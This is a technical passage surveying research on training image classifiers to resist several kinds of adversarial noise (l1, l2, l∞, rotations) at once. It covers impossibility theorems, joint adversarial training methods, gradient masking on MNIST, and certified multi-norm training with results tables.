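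2. The l1 attacker replaces x₀ with −x₀. This changes one number by 2 and gives the strong feature the distribution that belongs to the other class, while the weak features are unchanged.

The results are as follows, with the sign showing which class each group of features now resembles:

| True class | After the l∞ attack | After the l1 attack |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | strong +, weak − | strong −, weak + |
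| −1 | strong −, weak + | strong +, weak − |

Inputs of class +1 after the l∞ attack have the same distribution as inputs of class −1 after the l1 attack. Likewise, inputs of class −1 after the l∞ attack have the same distribution as inputs of class +1 after the l1 attack. A classifier that receives a "strong +, weak −" input therefore cannot tell which class and attack produced it, and the two possibilities require opposite answers.

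To turn this into a bound, let a be the probability that f answers +1 on "strong +, weak −" inputs, and let b be the probability that it answers +1 on "strong −, weak +" inputs. The two classes are equally common, so

accuracy under the l∞ attack = ½ · a + ½ · (1 − b)

accuracy under the l1 attack = ½ · b + ½ · (1 − a)

The a's and b's cancel in the sum, which is exactly 1 for any classifier, so the two error rates also sum to 1. The strongest attacks in each family cause at least as many errors as these two, so the two risks sum to at least 1 and average at least 1/2. The union risk is at least as high as the average, and is therefore at least 1/2 too. A classifier that always answers +1 has a risk of exactly 1/2 under both attacks, so the bound cannot be any higher.

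The proof holds for any kind of classifier, so a larger network or more training data would not help. The attackers need to know the true label but nothing about the network.

The argument extends to other pairs of norms lp and lq with 1/p + 1/q = 1 and p below 2. Flipping the strong feature takes a perturbation of size 2 in any norm. Flipping all the weak features takes a perturbation of size 2α√d in the l1 norm, which grows with the number of features, but only 2α/√d in the l∞ norm, which shrinks. In the l2 norm the size is 2α for any d, so increasing d gives neither kind of feature an advantage.

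The impossibility result depends on the sizes of the attacks. In an appendix, Tramèr and Boneh reduce the l∞ attack from 2η to 1.5η and increase the l1 attack from 2 to 3, with α = 2 and a strong feature that is right about 97.7% of the time. They then construct a classifier with a union accuracy of about 65%. It combines a weighted sum of the weak features with the sign of x₀, and because it uses only the sign, an l1 attacker gains nothing by pushing x₀ far past zero. Reducing the l∞ attack by a quarter therefore makes it possible to resist both attacks to some degree, even though the l1 attack is stronger.

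Demontis and colleagues had already shown in 2016 that a linear classifier designed to resist l∞ noise is vulnerable to l1 noise, as one of Tramèr and Boneh's NeurIPS reviewers pointed out. Theorem 1 covers every classifier, linear or not, but only for one artificial distribution.

### Theorem 2: l∞ noise against rotations

For rotations and shifts, Tramèr and Boneh arrange the features in a two-dimensional grid, like pixels. The weak features all have the same distribution, so rearranging them makes no difference. A small rotation or shift therefore helps the attacker only by moving the strong feature, and the theorem lets the attacker move it to any of N positions. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give 7 × 7 = 49 positions. The strong feature is now normally distributed with mean y and standard deviation 1/α, instead of being exactly +1 or −1.

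A classifier can resist the movement by ignoring all N positions and summing the remaining weak features, but l∞ noise then defeats it as before. If it uses the strong feature instead, it resists l∞ noise, but the attacker can move that feature out of its expected place.

Moving a number does not change its sign, but a rotation can still make the strong feature point to the wrong class because the weak features are random. Suppose that the true class is +1 and that α is 2. The strong feature is then usually near +1. The 48 neighbouring weak features vary by about 1 either way, so around ten of them lie between −1.5 and −0.5. The attacker moves one of these into the strong position and puts the strong feature among the other weak ones, where a value near +1 is unremarkable. The input now looks like "strong −, weak +", the same pattern that the l∞ attack gives to inputs from class −1.

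The disguise isn't perfect, because the group of N numbers now contains one unusually positive value too many. The larger the group, the harder this is to detect. The proof shows that the difference between the disguised distribution and the one it imitates shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, and the rest follows as in Theorem 1:

R_avg ≥ 1/2 − O(1/√N)

The O(…) term is at most a constant times 1/√N, but the formula doesn't specify the constant, so it gives no number for 49 positions. Tramèr and Boneh estimated the figure by simulation for α = 2 and at least 200 weak features. One classifier has a risk below 10% under the l∞ attack and another does under the movement, but no single classifier can have an average risk below about 42.5%. Guessing gives 50%, so the two families are nearly, but not fully, mutually exclusive.

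This model of rotation is less realistic than Theorem 1's model of noise. Rotating a real photograph moves all its pixels together, and the edges and shapes around any important pixel show where it has gone. The weak features in the theorem are independent of each other and don't provide this information.

### Training on several attacks at once

To see whether real networks face the same conflict, Tramèr and Boneh extended adversarial training to several families of attack. For each training picture, the program runs one attack from every family. The "max" strategy trains only on the attacked picture with the highest loss, which corresponds to minimising the union risk. The "avg" strategy trains on all of them and averages the losses, which corresponds to minimising the average risk. The computation needed for either strategy grows in proportion to the number of families.

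They also needed a faster l1 attack. Standard l1 projected gradient descent changes only the value with the largest gradient at each step, so it needs many steps to change even a few dozen values. Their Sparse l1 Descent attack (SLIDE) changes all the values whose gradients are in the top few per cent, skipping any that are already at 0 or 1 and cannot move further. When they kept that percentage fixed during training, the network overfitted to it, so they drew it at random between 0.5% and 20% for each attack, which is about 15 to 600 values per step on a CIFAR-10 picture.

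*Mind the box* (2021) found a weakness in the l1 attacks of this period. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, and the attacks combined this limit with the l1 limit only approximately, so they could not try some of the allowed changes. The l1 accuracies from 2019 are therefore probably somewhat too high.

If there were no trade-off, a single network could match a specialist (a network trained on one family) in every family. Its average robust accuracy would then be the mean of the specialists' accuracies, and its union accuracy could be as high as the lowest specialist's accuracy. Tramèr and Boneh use these two numbers as ideal values. The second may be unreachable even without a trade-off, because different attacks might succeed on different pictures.

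### Results on CIFAR-10

The CIFAR-10 attacks had sizes of 4/255 for l∞, half the usual limit, and 2000/255 (about 7.8) for l1, which is about two-thirds of the usual 12. Accuracies in per cent were:

| Training | Unaltered | l∞ | l1 | Union | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 95.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| l∞ only | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 43.7 |
| l1 only | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 | 59.8 |
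| "avg" | 91.1 | 64.1 | 60.8 | 59.4 | 62.5 |
| "max" | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 | 64.1 |
| ideal | – | 71.0 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 68.6 |

(The averages for the two specialists are the means of their l∞ and l1 columns. The published table has 44.9 and 60.0, which do not match those columns.)

The "max" network's accuracy is 5.1 points below the ideal union accuracy and 4.5 points below the ideal average. Tramèr and Boneh call this gap significant, but its size is uncertain because they tested on 1,000 pictures, so each figure has a margin of error of about three points either way. The gap is also small compared with the 46 points the network gained over the l∞ specialist under l1 noise. Under l∞ noise, it lost about five points to that specialist.

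The l1 specialist was trained without l∞ noise, but its training still raised accuracy under that noise from zero to 53.4%, about three-quarters of the l∞ specialist's score. In this experiment, then, the two families don't behave like the mutually exclusive ones in the theorem, where resisting one attack better always means resisting the other worse.

The "max" network's union accuracy is also close to its single-family accuracies. If the l∞ and l1 attacks succeeded independently of each other, its union accuracy would be about 41% (0.657 × 0.625) instead of 61.1%. Evidently, for most pictures, either both attacks succeed or both fail. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that some pictures are easier to classify robustly whatever the attack.

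The results for l∞ noise combined with rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels were similar:

| Training | Unaltered | l∞ | Rotation and shift | Union | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ only | 92.0 | 71.0 | 8.9 | 8.7 | 40.0 |
| rotation and shift only | 94.9 | 0.0 | 82.5 | 0.0 | 41.3 |
| "avg" | 93.6 | 67.8 | 78.2 | 65.2 | 73.0 |
| "max" | 93.1 | 69.6 | 75.2 | 65.7 | 72.4 |
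| ideal | – | 71.0 | 82.5 | 71.0 | 76.8 |

The specialists differ much more here, and each fails almost completely against the other's attack, so a union accuracy of 65.7% is a large improvement on the specialists' 8.7% and 0.0%. Union accuracy still covers only attacks from one family per picture, and the "max" network did worse when Tramèr and Boneh mixed noise and rotation on the same picture.

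At least part of the remaining gap seems to come from the training method. Tramèr and Boneh point out that the black edges of a rotated or shifted picture are easy to detect, so a program could send pictures with such edges to the rotation specialist and all others to the l∞ specialist. This would reach the ideal average of 76.8%, though not necessarily the ideal union accuracy. The "avg" training strategy, which was supposed to maximise the same average, reached only 73.0%.

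The jointly trained networks reached 100% accuracy on the training data, resisting every attack on those pictures and failing only on new ones. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the networks memorised more because they couldn't find features that resist both attacks. That would fit the theorem, since a network could also memorise a finite sample of the artificial data. But the same would happen if such features exist and 50,000 training pictures are too few to learn them.

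### The gradient masking on MNIST

Joint training gave worse results on MNIST, usually the easiest of the datasets, when it covered three norms. The attack sizes were 0.3 for l∞, 10 for l1 and 2 for l2, and the accuracies (%) were:

| Training | Unaltered | l∞ | l1 | l2 | Union | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 99.4 | 0.0 | 12.4 | 8.5 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| l∞ only | 99.1 | 91.1 | 12.1 | 11.3 | 6.8 | 38.2 |
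| l1 only | 98.9 | 0.0 | 78.5 | 50.6 | 0.0 | 43.0 |
| l2 only | 98.5 | 0.4 | 68.0 | 71.8 | 0.4 | 46.7 |
| "avg" | 97.3 | 76.7 | 53.9 | 58.3 | 49.9 | 63.0 |
| "max" | 97.2 | 71.7 | 62.6 | 56.0 | 52.4 | 63.4 |
| ideal | – | 91.1 | 78.5 | 71.8 | 71.8 | 80.5 |

The better of the two strategies is 19 points below the ideal union accuracy, compared with five points on CIFAR-10. Joint training on l∞ noise and rotations worked much better on MNIST, with a union accuracy of 83.8% compared with an ideal of 91.4%.

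Tramèr and Boneh traced part of the three-norm failure to gradient masking. Under l2 attacks by projected gradient descent, the network trained on l∞ attacks kept 78.1% accuracy, more than the 74.7% of the network trained on those l2 attacks. But it kept only 14.0% under the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's final answers and no gradients. Its accuracy under l1 attacks followed the same pattern, at 66.9% under SLIDE and 15.0% under the Pointwise Attack. Schott and colleagues invented the Pointwise Attack, which adds random black and white dots until the label changes, then restores the original pixels one at a time wherever the label stays wrong.

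The cause was visible in the first layer of the network. Almost all its filters had very small weights. Three had a single large weight each and worked as thresholds, with an output of the form

ReLU(c · (x − 0.3)) or ReLU(c · (x − 0.7))

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the first kind of filter outputs zero until the pixel value x exceeds 0.3. Nearly all MNIST pixels are black (0) or white (1). The l∞ attacker can raise a black pixel to at most 0.3 and lower a white one to no less than 0.7, so the attack can't switch either kind of filter on or off at these pixels. This is a simple and effective defence against l∞ noise, much like the rounding that gave Schott and colleagues' ordinary network 64% accuracy.

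An l1 attacker with a budget of 10 can turn ten black pixels fully white, and an l2 attacker with a budget of 2 can do it to four, so both can switch filters on. But while a pixel is below 0.3, the filter's gradient is zero, so it doesn't show a gradient attack which pixels are worth changing. The loss stays flat until some pixel crosses the threshold, then jumps sharply. Attacks that try changes and check the label can find these jumps.

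The networks trained on all three norms learned the same thresholds. They were trained only against gradient attacks, and the thresholds hid the gradients those attacks needed, so the networks appeared to resist l1 and l2 noise without really doing so. Gradient attacks alone would have put the "max" network's accuracy at roughly 70% in every norm. The gradient-free attacks lowered its l2 accuracy to 56.0% and its union accuracy to 52.4%.

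The figure of about 50% therefore reflects a failure of training with gradient attacks as well as any real conflict between the norms. Learning the thresholds would have lowered the training loss of the models trained only against l1 or l2 noise, but their training happened to reach other solutions that held up much better against gradient-free attacks. Tramèr and Boneh suggest training on gradient-free attacks or using certified defences, and expect both to take a lot of computation. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) soon proposed another way of combining the attacks during training.

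The masking seems to be specific to MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the gradient-based attack SLIDE cut the l∞ specialist's accuracy to 19.4%, while the gradient-free Pointwise Attack left it at 52.7%. One of Tramèr and Boneh's reviewers noticed this too, and added that the trade-off also looked smaller on CIFAR-10. The reviewer concluded that some of the results might be artefacts of MNIST.

### Whether natural images share the conflict

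Theorem 1 gives a case in which no classifier does better than guessing, which proves that a conflict between two attacks can be unavoidable. The proof relies on one attack on one class producing the same inputs as the other attack on the other class. Whether natural images are such a case depends on whether they share this property.

At the usual attack sizes, the theorem's bound almost certainly doesn't apply to real pictures. A cat with faint noise all over it doesn't look like a dog with a dozen bright dots, and a person could tell them apart without knowing which attack to expect. If people can label the pictures correctly under every attack in the list, a classifier that resists all of them is possible in principle, so the bound can't apply.

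Tramèr and Boneh don't claim that their theorem carries over to real data. They write that distributions like theirs are much simpler and need not be evidence that adversarial examples are inevitable. They suggest that current networks rely on superficial statistics of images, which may resemble the features in the theorem, with a few that are strong but easy to overwrite and many that are faint but informative together. A network limited to such features would face the conflict even though a person does not. This is plausible, but the experiments don't test it directly. They show that networks trained against several attacks do worse than networks trained against just one, which could also result from weak attacks during training, too little data or too small a network.

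Later experiments have also found that joint training falls short of specialised training. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* reports that even its best joint training method matched specialised networks in only one setting, where the attacker applies a rotation and l∞ noise to the same picture. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) measured how further training on one attack changed a network's robustness to the others. Some pairs of attacks helped each other and others interfered substantially, so the conflict seems to depend on the pair. The individual measurements are noisy, though. Training on an attack sometimes even reduced robustness to that same attack, which the paper attributes to unstable results early in training.

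## Training one network against l1, l2 and l∞ noise together

Tramèr and Boneh's "max" strategy runs a separate attack in each norm from start to finish, then trains on whichever result has the highest loss. Maini, Wong and Kolter, in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, compare the norms at every step of a single attack. They used this attack to train the first CIFAR-10 network that resisted l1, l2 and l∞ noise together. Tramèr and Boneh had covered only l1 and l∞ noise on CIFAR-10.

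### Multi steepest descent

The method is called multi steepest descent (MSD), although its steps climb the loss. The attack starts with no noise and repeats four operations:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current noisy picture.
2. For each norm, take the step that should raise the loss most, given a fixed step length in that norm.
3. Project each of the three candidates back into its own norm's limit.
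4. Run the network on all three candidates and keep the one with the highest loss as the start of the next step.

Suppose that a picture has only three values and that the gradient is (6, −3, 2). The candidates could be:

| Norm | Step length | Change to the three values | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ | 0.02 | +0.02, −0.02, +0.02 | 0.22 |
| l2 | 0.07 | +0.06, −0.03, +0.02 | 0.49 |
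| l1 | 0.10 | +0.10, 0, 0 | 0.60 |

The l∞ step changes every value by the same amount, the l2 step changes each in proportion to its gradient, and the l1 step changes only the value with the largest gradient. In practice, Maini and colleagues spread the l1 step over several values, as SLIDE does. Predictions of the loss from the gradient hold only for very small steps, so MSD compares the actual losses.

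Unlike separate attacks, MSD can switch norms between steps, for example by taking an l1 step after ten l∞ steps. It projects each candidate back within the limit for that candidate's norm, so the noise always stays within at least one of the three limits and is a valid attack in the union threat model. MSD also takes less compute than "max", because its three candidates share one gradient.

Maini and colleagues trained small CIFAR-10 networks with attack sizes of 0.03 for l∞, 0.5 for l2 and 12 for l1. They tested them on 1,000 pictures with many attacks, including gradient-free ones. The accuracies (%) in their 2020 conference paper were:

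| Training | Unaltered | l∞ | l2 | l1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ only | 83.3 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| l2 only | 90.2 | 28.3 | 61.6 | 46.6 | 27.5 |
| l1 only | 73.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| "max" | 81.0 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| "avg" | 84.6 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| MSD | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

MSD's union accuracy was 47.0%, 6.4 points above the previous best of 40.6%. It was only one point below the same network's l∞ accuracy, so when the network classified a picture correctly under l∞ noise, it nearly always did so under l1 and l2 noise too.

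"Max" did worse than "avg" here, which is odd because "max" directly optimizes for union accuracy. The l1 specialist's 7.9% accuracy under l1 noise suggests a problem with the l1 attack used in training. If that attack was too weak, "max" would seldom have selected its examples, and the network would have learned little from them.

On MNIST, at sizes of 0.3, 2 and 10, MSD reached a union accuracy of 58.4%, compared with 42.1% for "max" and 34.9% for "avg". Tramèr and Boneh had reported 52.4% and 49.9% for these two strategies at the same sizes, so MSD's lead could be as small as six points. But the tests differed, because Maini and colleagues restarted each attack ten times from random points, which they found made the attacks considerably more successful.

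MSD was also easier to train. In a search over training settings for MNIST, about 40% of the MSD runs passed 50% union accuracy, while only 10% of the "max" runs passed even 40%. Most failures came from the gradient masking that Tramèr and Boneh had found, with the same kind of thresholds in the first layer.

MSD no longer outperformed "max" when other researchers retrained both on CIFAR-10, as described below. Scionis and colleagues also re-tested Maini and colleagues' original network in 2026.

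### How safety in two norms can imply safety in a third

All these methods generate l2 attacks during training, which may be unnecessary in some cases. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, worked out how much l2 robustness follows from robustness to l1 and l∞ noise.

The argument is exact for an affine classifier, which computes each score as a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, so the boundary between two classes is flat. If the l1 ball and the l∞ ball around a picture both lie on the correct side of a flat boundary, so does every line segment from a point in one to a point in the other. These segments fill the convex hull of the two balls, which is much larger than the balls themselves.

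Noise that moves one value of an image by 0.1 and the other 3,071 by 0.008 has an l∞ length of 0.1, an l1 length of about 24.7 and an l2 length of 0.45. It exceeds the usual l∞ limit of 8/255 and the usual l1 limit of 12. But it is the average of two allowed kinds of noise, one that moves every value by 0.016 and one that moves only the value changed by 0.1, by 0.184. An affine classifier that resists all noise within either limit must therefore resist this noise too.

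A short calculation shows how large an l2 ball fits inside the hull. Let m be the true class's lead over another class, and let w be the list of weights that determines how noise changes this lead. The most that each kind of noise can take off the lead is

l1 noise of size ε₁: ε₁ · max|wᵢ|

l∞ noise of size ε∞: ε∞ · Σ|wᵢ|

l2 noise of size ε₂: ε₂ · √(Σwᵢ²)

If the classifier is safe from the first two, then max|wᵢ| is less than m/ε₁ and Σ|wᵢ| is less than m/ε∞. The sum of the squared weights is at most the largest weight times the sum of all of them, so

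Σwᵢ² ≤ max|wᵢ| · Σ|wᵢ| < m² / (ε₁ · ε∞)

An l2 attack must therefore be larger than √(ε₁ · ε∞) to change the classifier's answer. For ε₁ = 12 and ε∞ = 8/255, this is about 0.6136.

Croce and Hein's formula gives the exact radius of the largest l2 ball in the hull:

ε₁ / √(ε₁/ε∞ − α + α²)

where α is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞. Here the ratio is 382.5 and α is 0.5, so the radius is 12/√382.25 = 0.614. (Their later paper prints 0.6178, which does not match the formula.) The usual l2 limit is 0.5, so an affine classifier that resists l1 and l∞ noise at the usual CIFAR-10 sizes automatically resists l2 noise as well.

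The result depends heavily on the chosen sizes:

| Pictures | l1 size | l∞ size | l2 radius in the hull | l2 size to resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, usual sizes | 12 | 8/255 | 0.61 | 0.5 |
| MNIST, as in Maini and colleagues | 10 | 0.3 | 1.74 | 2 |
| ImageNet, as in Croce and Hein's later work | 255 | 4/255 | 2.00 | 2 |
| ImageNet, as in Scionis and colleagues | 40 | 4/255 | 0.79 | 3 |

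On MNIST, and on ImageNet with the last set of noise sizes, even an affine classifier could resist both l1 and l∞ noise but still fail under l2 noise.

### Why the hull is only a guide for deep networks

A deep network's boundary need not be flat. A ReLU network is piecewise affine, meaning it divides the space of possible pictures into regions and acts as a different affine classifier in each. The boundary can bend wherever two regions meet, so it could avoid both balls but still pass through the part of their convex hull that lies outside them.

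In that case, the only l2 guarantee comes from the two balls themselves. Croce and Hein give this radius as

√( ε∞² + (ε₁ − ε∞)² / (d − 1) )

where d is the number of values in the picture. For CIFAR-10 it is 0.218, less than half the usual l2 limit. The smallest noise outside both balls changes one value by 8/255 and every other value by about one step on the 0–255 scale. This radius shrinks as pictures get larger, whereas the hull's radius does not depend on d.

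Croce and Hein designed a training method that makes the hull argument usable for small ReLU networks. For each training picture, it measures the distance to the nearest region boundaries and to the decision boundaries, in both the l1 and the l∞ norm. It adds a penalty of

max(0, 1 − distance/γ)

for every boundary closer than a target distance γ. This pushes the boundaries away until the picture sits in a wide region where the network is affine, and the hull argument then applies within that region. The method, MMR-Universal, never computes an l2 distance.

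On CIFAR-10, MMR-Universal had a certified union accuracy of 35.4% across the three norms and a union accuracy of 36.2% under attack, so the lower and upper bounds are close. The best competing method had a certified union accuracy of 2.0%, and most had 0%. A network trained adversarially on all three norms had a higher union accuracy under attack, 42.9%, but the verification programs could not certify it on any picture.

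These were the first networks with useful guarantees across the three norms, but the guarantees covered only small attacks. On CIFAR-10, the attack sizes were 2 for l1, 0.1 for l2 and 2/255 for l∞, a sixth to a quarter of the usual sizes. Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures was only 53.0%. On MNIST, the certified union accuracy was 79.2% at sizes of 1 for l1, 0.3 for l2 and 0.1 for l∞.

### Training on the two extreme norms

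Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, applied the geometry to ordinary adversarial training. They dropped the l2 attack and trained on l1 and l∞ noise only, a method they call extreme-norm adversarial training (E-AT). Each batch of pictures gets one of the two attacks. The probability of choosing l1 is

error under l1 / (error under l1 + error under l∞)

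where both errors are running averages from training. If a network gets 92% of pictures wrong under l1 noise and 52% under l∞ noise, the program picks the l1 attack 64% of the time. This directs most of the training towards the weaker norm, which largely determines union accuracy. (The bandit method of 2025 learns a similar choice among 21 attacks.)

One epoch, a full pass through the training pictures, took 160 seconds with E-AT on a small CIFAR-10 network. It took 306 seconds with MSD, 466 with "max" and 151 with l∞ noise alone. Croce and Hein also trained the same kind of network from scratch with each method, at the usual sizes. SAT, a method from Madaan and colleagues, picks one of the three norms at random for each batch. The accuracies (%) were:

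| Training | Union | Average | l∞ | l2 | l1 | Unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ only | 6.3 | 38.0 | 48.1 | 59.7 | 6.3 | 84.0 |
| l2 only | 20.9 | 40.5 | 27.3 | 68.7 | 25.3 | 88.9 |
| l1 only | 22.1 | 48.8 | 22.1 | 64.9 | 59.5 | 85.9 |
| SAT | 40.4 | 54.2 | 40.7 | 68.0 | 54.0 | 83.9 |
| "avg" | 40.1 | 53.8 | 40.8 | 68.4 | 52.1 | 84.6 |
| "max" | 44.0 | 53.4 | 45.7 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 80.4 |
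| MSD | 43.9 | 53.4 | 44.9 | 65.9 | 49.5 | 81.1 |
| E-AT | 42.4 | 54.2 | 43.0 | 66.4 | 53.0 | 81.9 |

"Max" and MSD now perform equally well, so the 12-point gap that Maini and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 probably came from how they trained "max". The network trained only against l1 noise now reaches 59.5% accuracy under l1 noise instead of 7.9%, which suggests that the l1 attack was the weak part of the earlier training.

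The ranking also depends on the measure. SAT and E-AT have the highest average robust accuracy, but "max" and MSD have the highest union accuracy. Across the five joint methods, average robust accuracy varies by less than one point and union accuracy by almost four.

E-AT resisted l2 noise as well as "max" and MSD did, even though it wasn't trained on l2 noise. To test whether the hull explains this, Croce and Hein varied the noise sizes used in training, for example pairing an l∞ size of 4/255 with an l1 size of 24, and 16/255 with 6. Every pair gave the same hull radius, about 0.61, but the radius guaranteed by the two balls alone ranged from 0.13 to 0.44. The networks had nearly identical accuracy at each size of l2 noise, so the hull radius predicted l2 robustness much better than the radius from the balls alone, at least for this one architecture.

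Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, ran two tests with l2 noise larger than the hull's radius. In the first, they raised the l2 size to 1.5, more than twice the radius, and trained networks from scratch. E-AT kept only 25.5% accuracy under l2 noise, while "max", which trains on l2 noise, kept 35.7%. In the second, they left the l2 size at 0.5 and lowered the l∞ size to 2/255, which shrinks the radius to 0.31. E-AT still matched "max" under l2 noise, with 64.1% against 63.6%. So for these networks the hull is a rough guide to l2 robustness, which does not suddenly disappear at the hull's edge.

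### Fine-tuning networks that already resist one norm

E-AT takes little compute, so it is practical to apply it to a large network already trained against one norm. Croce and Hein started with a CIFAR-10 network that Gowal and colleagues had trained on l∞ noise and extra images. Its accuracy was 65.6% under l∞ noise but only 8.1% under l1. Three epochs of E-AT lowered l∞ accuracy to 54.3% but raised l1 accuracy to 58.3% and union accuracy from 8.1% to 51.2%. The best union accuracy that any method reached on the small network was 44.0%.

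Fine-tuning also works if the network was first trained against l2 noise; the same architecture then reached 49.7% union accuracy. Fine-tuning a network with no earlier adversarial training did not make it competitive.

On ImageNet, a single epoch of training raised a small vision transformer's union accuracy from 2.7% to 26.7%, with noise sizes of 255 for l1, 2 for l2 and 4/255 for l∞. Croce and Hein knew of no earlier multi-norm results on ImageNet. The hardest noise to resist was l1 on ImageNet and l∞ on CIFAR-10.

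Tramèr and Boneh's ideal value is the lowest accuracy among the specialists, and comparing a jointly trained network with it gives an idea of how much accuracy joint training still loses. For the large CIFAR-10 network, specialists with the same architecture reached 65.6% under l∞ noise, 81.7% under l2 and 70.2% under l1. The ideal union accuracy is therefore 65.6%, about 14 points above the fine-tuned network's. For the small network, the ideal is 48.1% and "max" reached 44.0%, about four points lower.

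The short training may explain part of the larger gap, since Croce and Hein found that more epochs kept improving union accuracy. But on the small network, three epochs of E-AT fine-tuning gave 42.2%, almost the same as training with E-AT from scratch.

### RAMP

When Jiang and Singh fine-tuned an l∞-robust network on l1 noise, its l∞ robustness dropped sharply within one epoch. E-AT had a similar problem. They designed their own method, RAMP, to prevent this drop by adding a term to the loss and changing how the weights are updated.

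The added term is a form of logit pairing (logits are a network's raw class scores). For each picture, the program creates one l∞ attack and one l1 attack. It then selects the pictures that the network still classifies correctly under the l∞ attack and compares the class probabilities p∞ and p₁ that the network gives to the two attacked versions:

L_KL = Σ p∞(c) · log( p∞(c) / p₁(c) ), summed over the classes c

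Suppose the network gives the l∞ version of a cat picture 70% for cat, 20% for dog and 10% for everything else, but gives the l1 version 30%, 60% and 10%. The term is then about 0.37, and would be zero if the two sets of probabilities matched. Minimising it pulls the prediction under l1 noise towards the correct one under l∞ noise. RAMP multiplies this term by a weight λ and adds it to the loss used in "max" training, which is the loss on the more harmful of the two attacks.

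Jiang and Singh choose the two norms whose balls have the largest volumes, which they say are l1 and l∞ at the usual CIFAR-10 sizes. But by the standard volume formulas, the l2 ball is larger than the l1 ball at those sizes, so the hull argument is a better reason for leaving l2 out.

The change to the updates, gradient projection, draws on ordinary training. In every epoch, the program starts from the current weights and produces two updates, one from ordinary training (gₙ) and one from adversarial training (gₐ). For each layer, it computes the cosine of the angle between them. If the cosine is positive, the program keeps that fraction of gₙ; otherwise it discards gₙ for that layer. The new weights are

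old weights + β · (the kept part of gₙ) + (1 − β) · gₐ

with β = 0.5. A layer with a cosine of 0.4 therefore changes by 0.2 · gₙ + 0.5 · gₐ. The idea is to recover some accuracy on unaltered pictures without working against the adversarial update. In a test with l∞ noise alone, it raised robust accuracy from 47.4% to 48.3% and clean accuracy from 84.2% to 84.5%.

Jiang and Singh fine-tuned several l∞-trained networks with both methods and tested them on the full test sets. Union accuracy is in per cent, with accuracy on unaltered pictures in brackets:

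| Network | E-AT | RAMP |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, largest network (Gowal and colleagues) | 51.6 (89.6) | 53.3 (90.6) |
| CIFAR-10, mid-sized network (Carmon and colleagues) | 47.9 (89.3) | 52.7 (89.2) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 41.6 (85.3) | 43.3 (84.3) |
| ImageNet, small vision transformer | 23.4 (68.4) | 29.1 (66.0) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 17.8 (58.2) | 20.9 (55.6) |

RAMP had higher union accuracy in every case. For the vision transformer, accuracy rose from 23.8% to 30.0% under l1 noise but fell by about two points under each of the other norms. Average robust accuracy therefore rose by less than one point, while union accuracy rose by almost six. Croce and Hein reported 26.7% for E-AT on the same kind of transformer, so RAMP's true advantage there may be smaller.

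Jiang and Singh did not have results for "max" or MSD on these larger networks. On the small CIFAR-10 network, where they did compare RAMP with "max", the results were much closer. Trained from scratch, RAMP reached 44.6% and "max" 44.0%, each with a standard deviation of more than half a point. When they fine-tuned at the two unusual sets of sizes, RAMP led "max" by 0.1 and 0.3 points. RAMP's main advantage over "max" is probably that it takes less computation, since it needs two attacks per picture instead of three.

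### Certified training for several norms

RAMP's figures come from attacks and are therefore upper bounds. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) adapted RAMP's ideas to certified training. Its method, CURE, builds on interval bound propagation, which carries a range for every value through the network instead of a single number. For example, if a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.1 and 0.3, a unit that computes 2a − b gives a result between 0.5 and 1.1. A picture is certified if the lowest possible score of the true class is above the highest possible score of every other class.

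The ranges get wider at each layer because the calculation ignores how values depend on each other, so many robust pictures fail this test. Training on the ranges keeps them narrow. CURE computes them for l2 and l∞ noise, trains on the worse of the two, and uses a version of logit pairing to bring the two sets of ranges closer. Jiang and colleagues then certified the finished networks with a more precise verification program.

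On CIFAR-10, with the usual sizes for l∞ and l2 but an l1 size of only 1, the results (%) were:

| Training | Unaltered | Certified l∞ | Certified l2 | Certified l1 | Certified union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ only | 51.8 | 36.3 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| l2 only | 78.6 | 0.0 | 56.5 | 75.8 | 0.0 |
| worse of l2 and l∞ | 51.5 | 33.9 | 19.5 | 21.6 | 16.8 |
| CURE from scratch | 49.5 | 34.2 | 28.1 | 32.0 | 26.3 |
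| CURE fine-tuning | 40.2 | 30.2 | 30.8 | 34.8 | 29.3 |

The 25.8% in the paper's abstract is the gain from 3.5% to 29.3%. On MNIST, at noise sizes of 0.3, 1 and 2, certified union accuracy rose from 38.5% to 70.5%. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, a simpler version that randomly assigns half of each batch to each norm did best. It reached 23.5%, compared with 12.9% for l∞ training alone.

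Compared with MMR-Universal, CURE's CIFAR-10 guarantee covers l∞ noise four times as large and l2 noise five times as large, but l1 noise only half as large. Its l1 limit of 1 is a twelfth of the usual one. CURE's certified 29.3% of pictures is well below RAMP's 53.3%, and it covers a much narrower range of attacks. The guarantee also greatly reduces ordinary accuracy, and the network mislabels about 60% of unaltered pictures.

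### Results from 2025 and 2026

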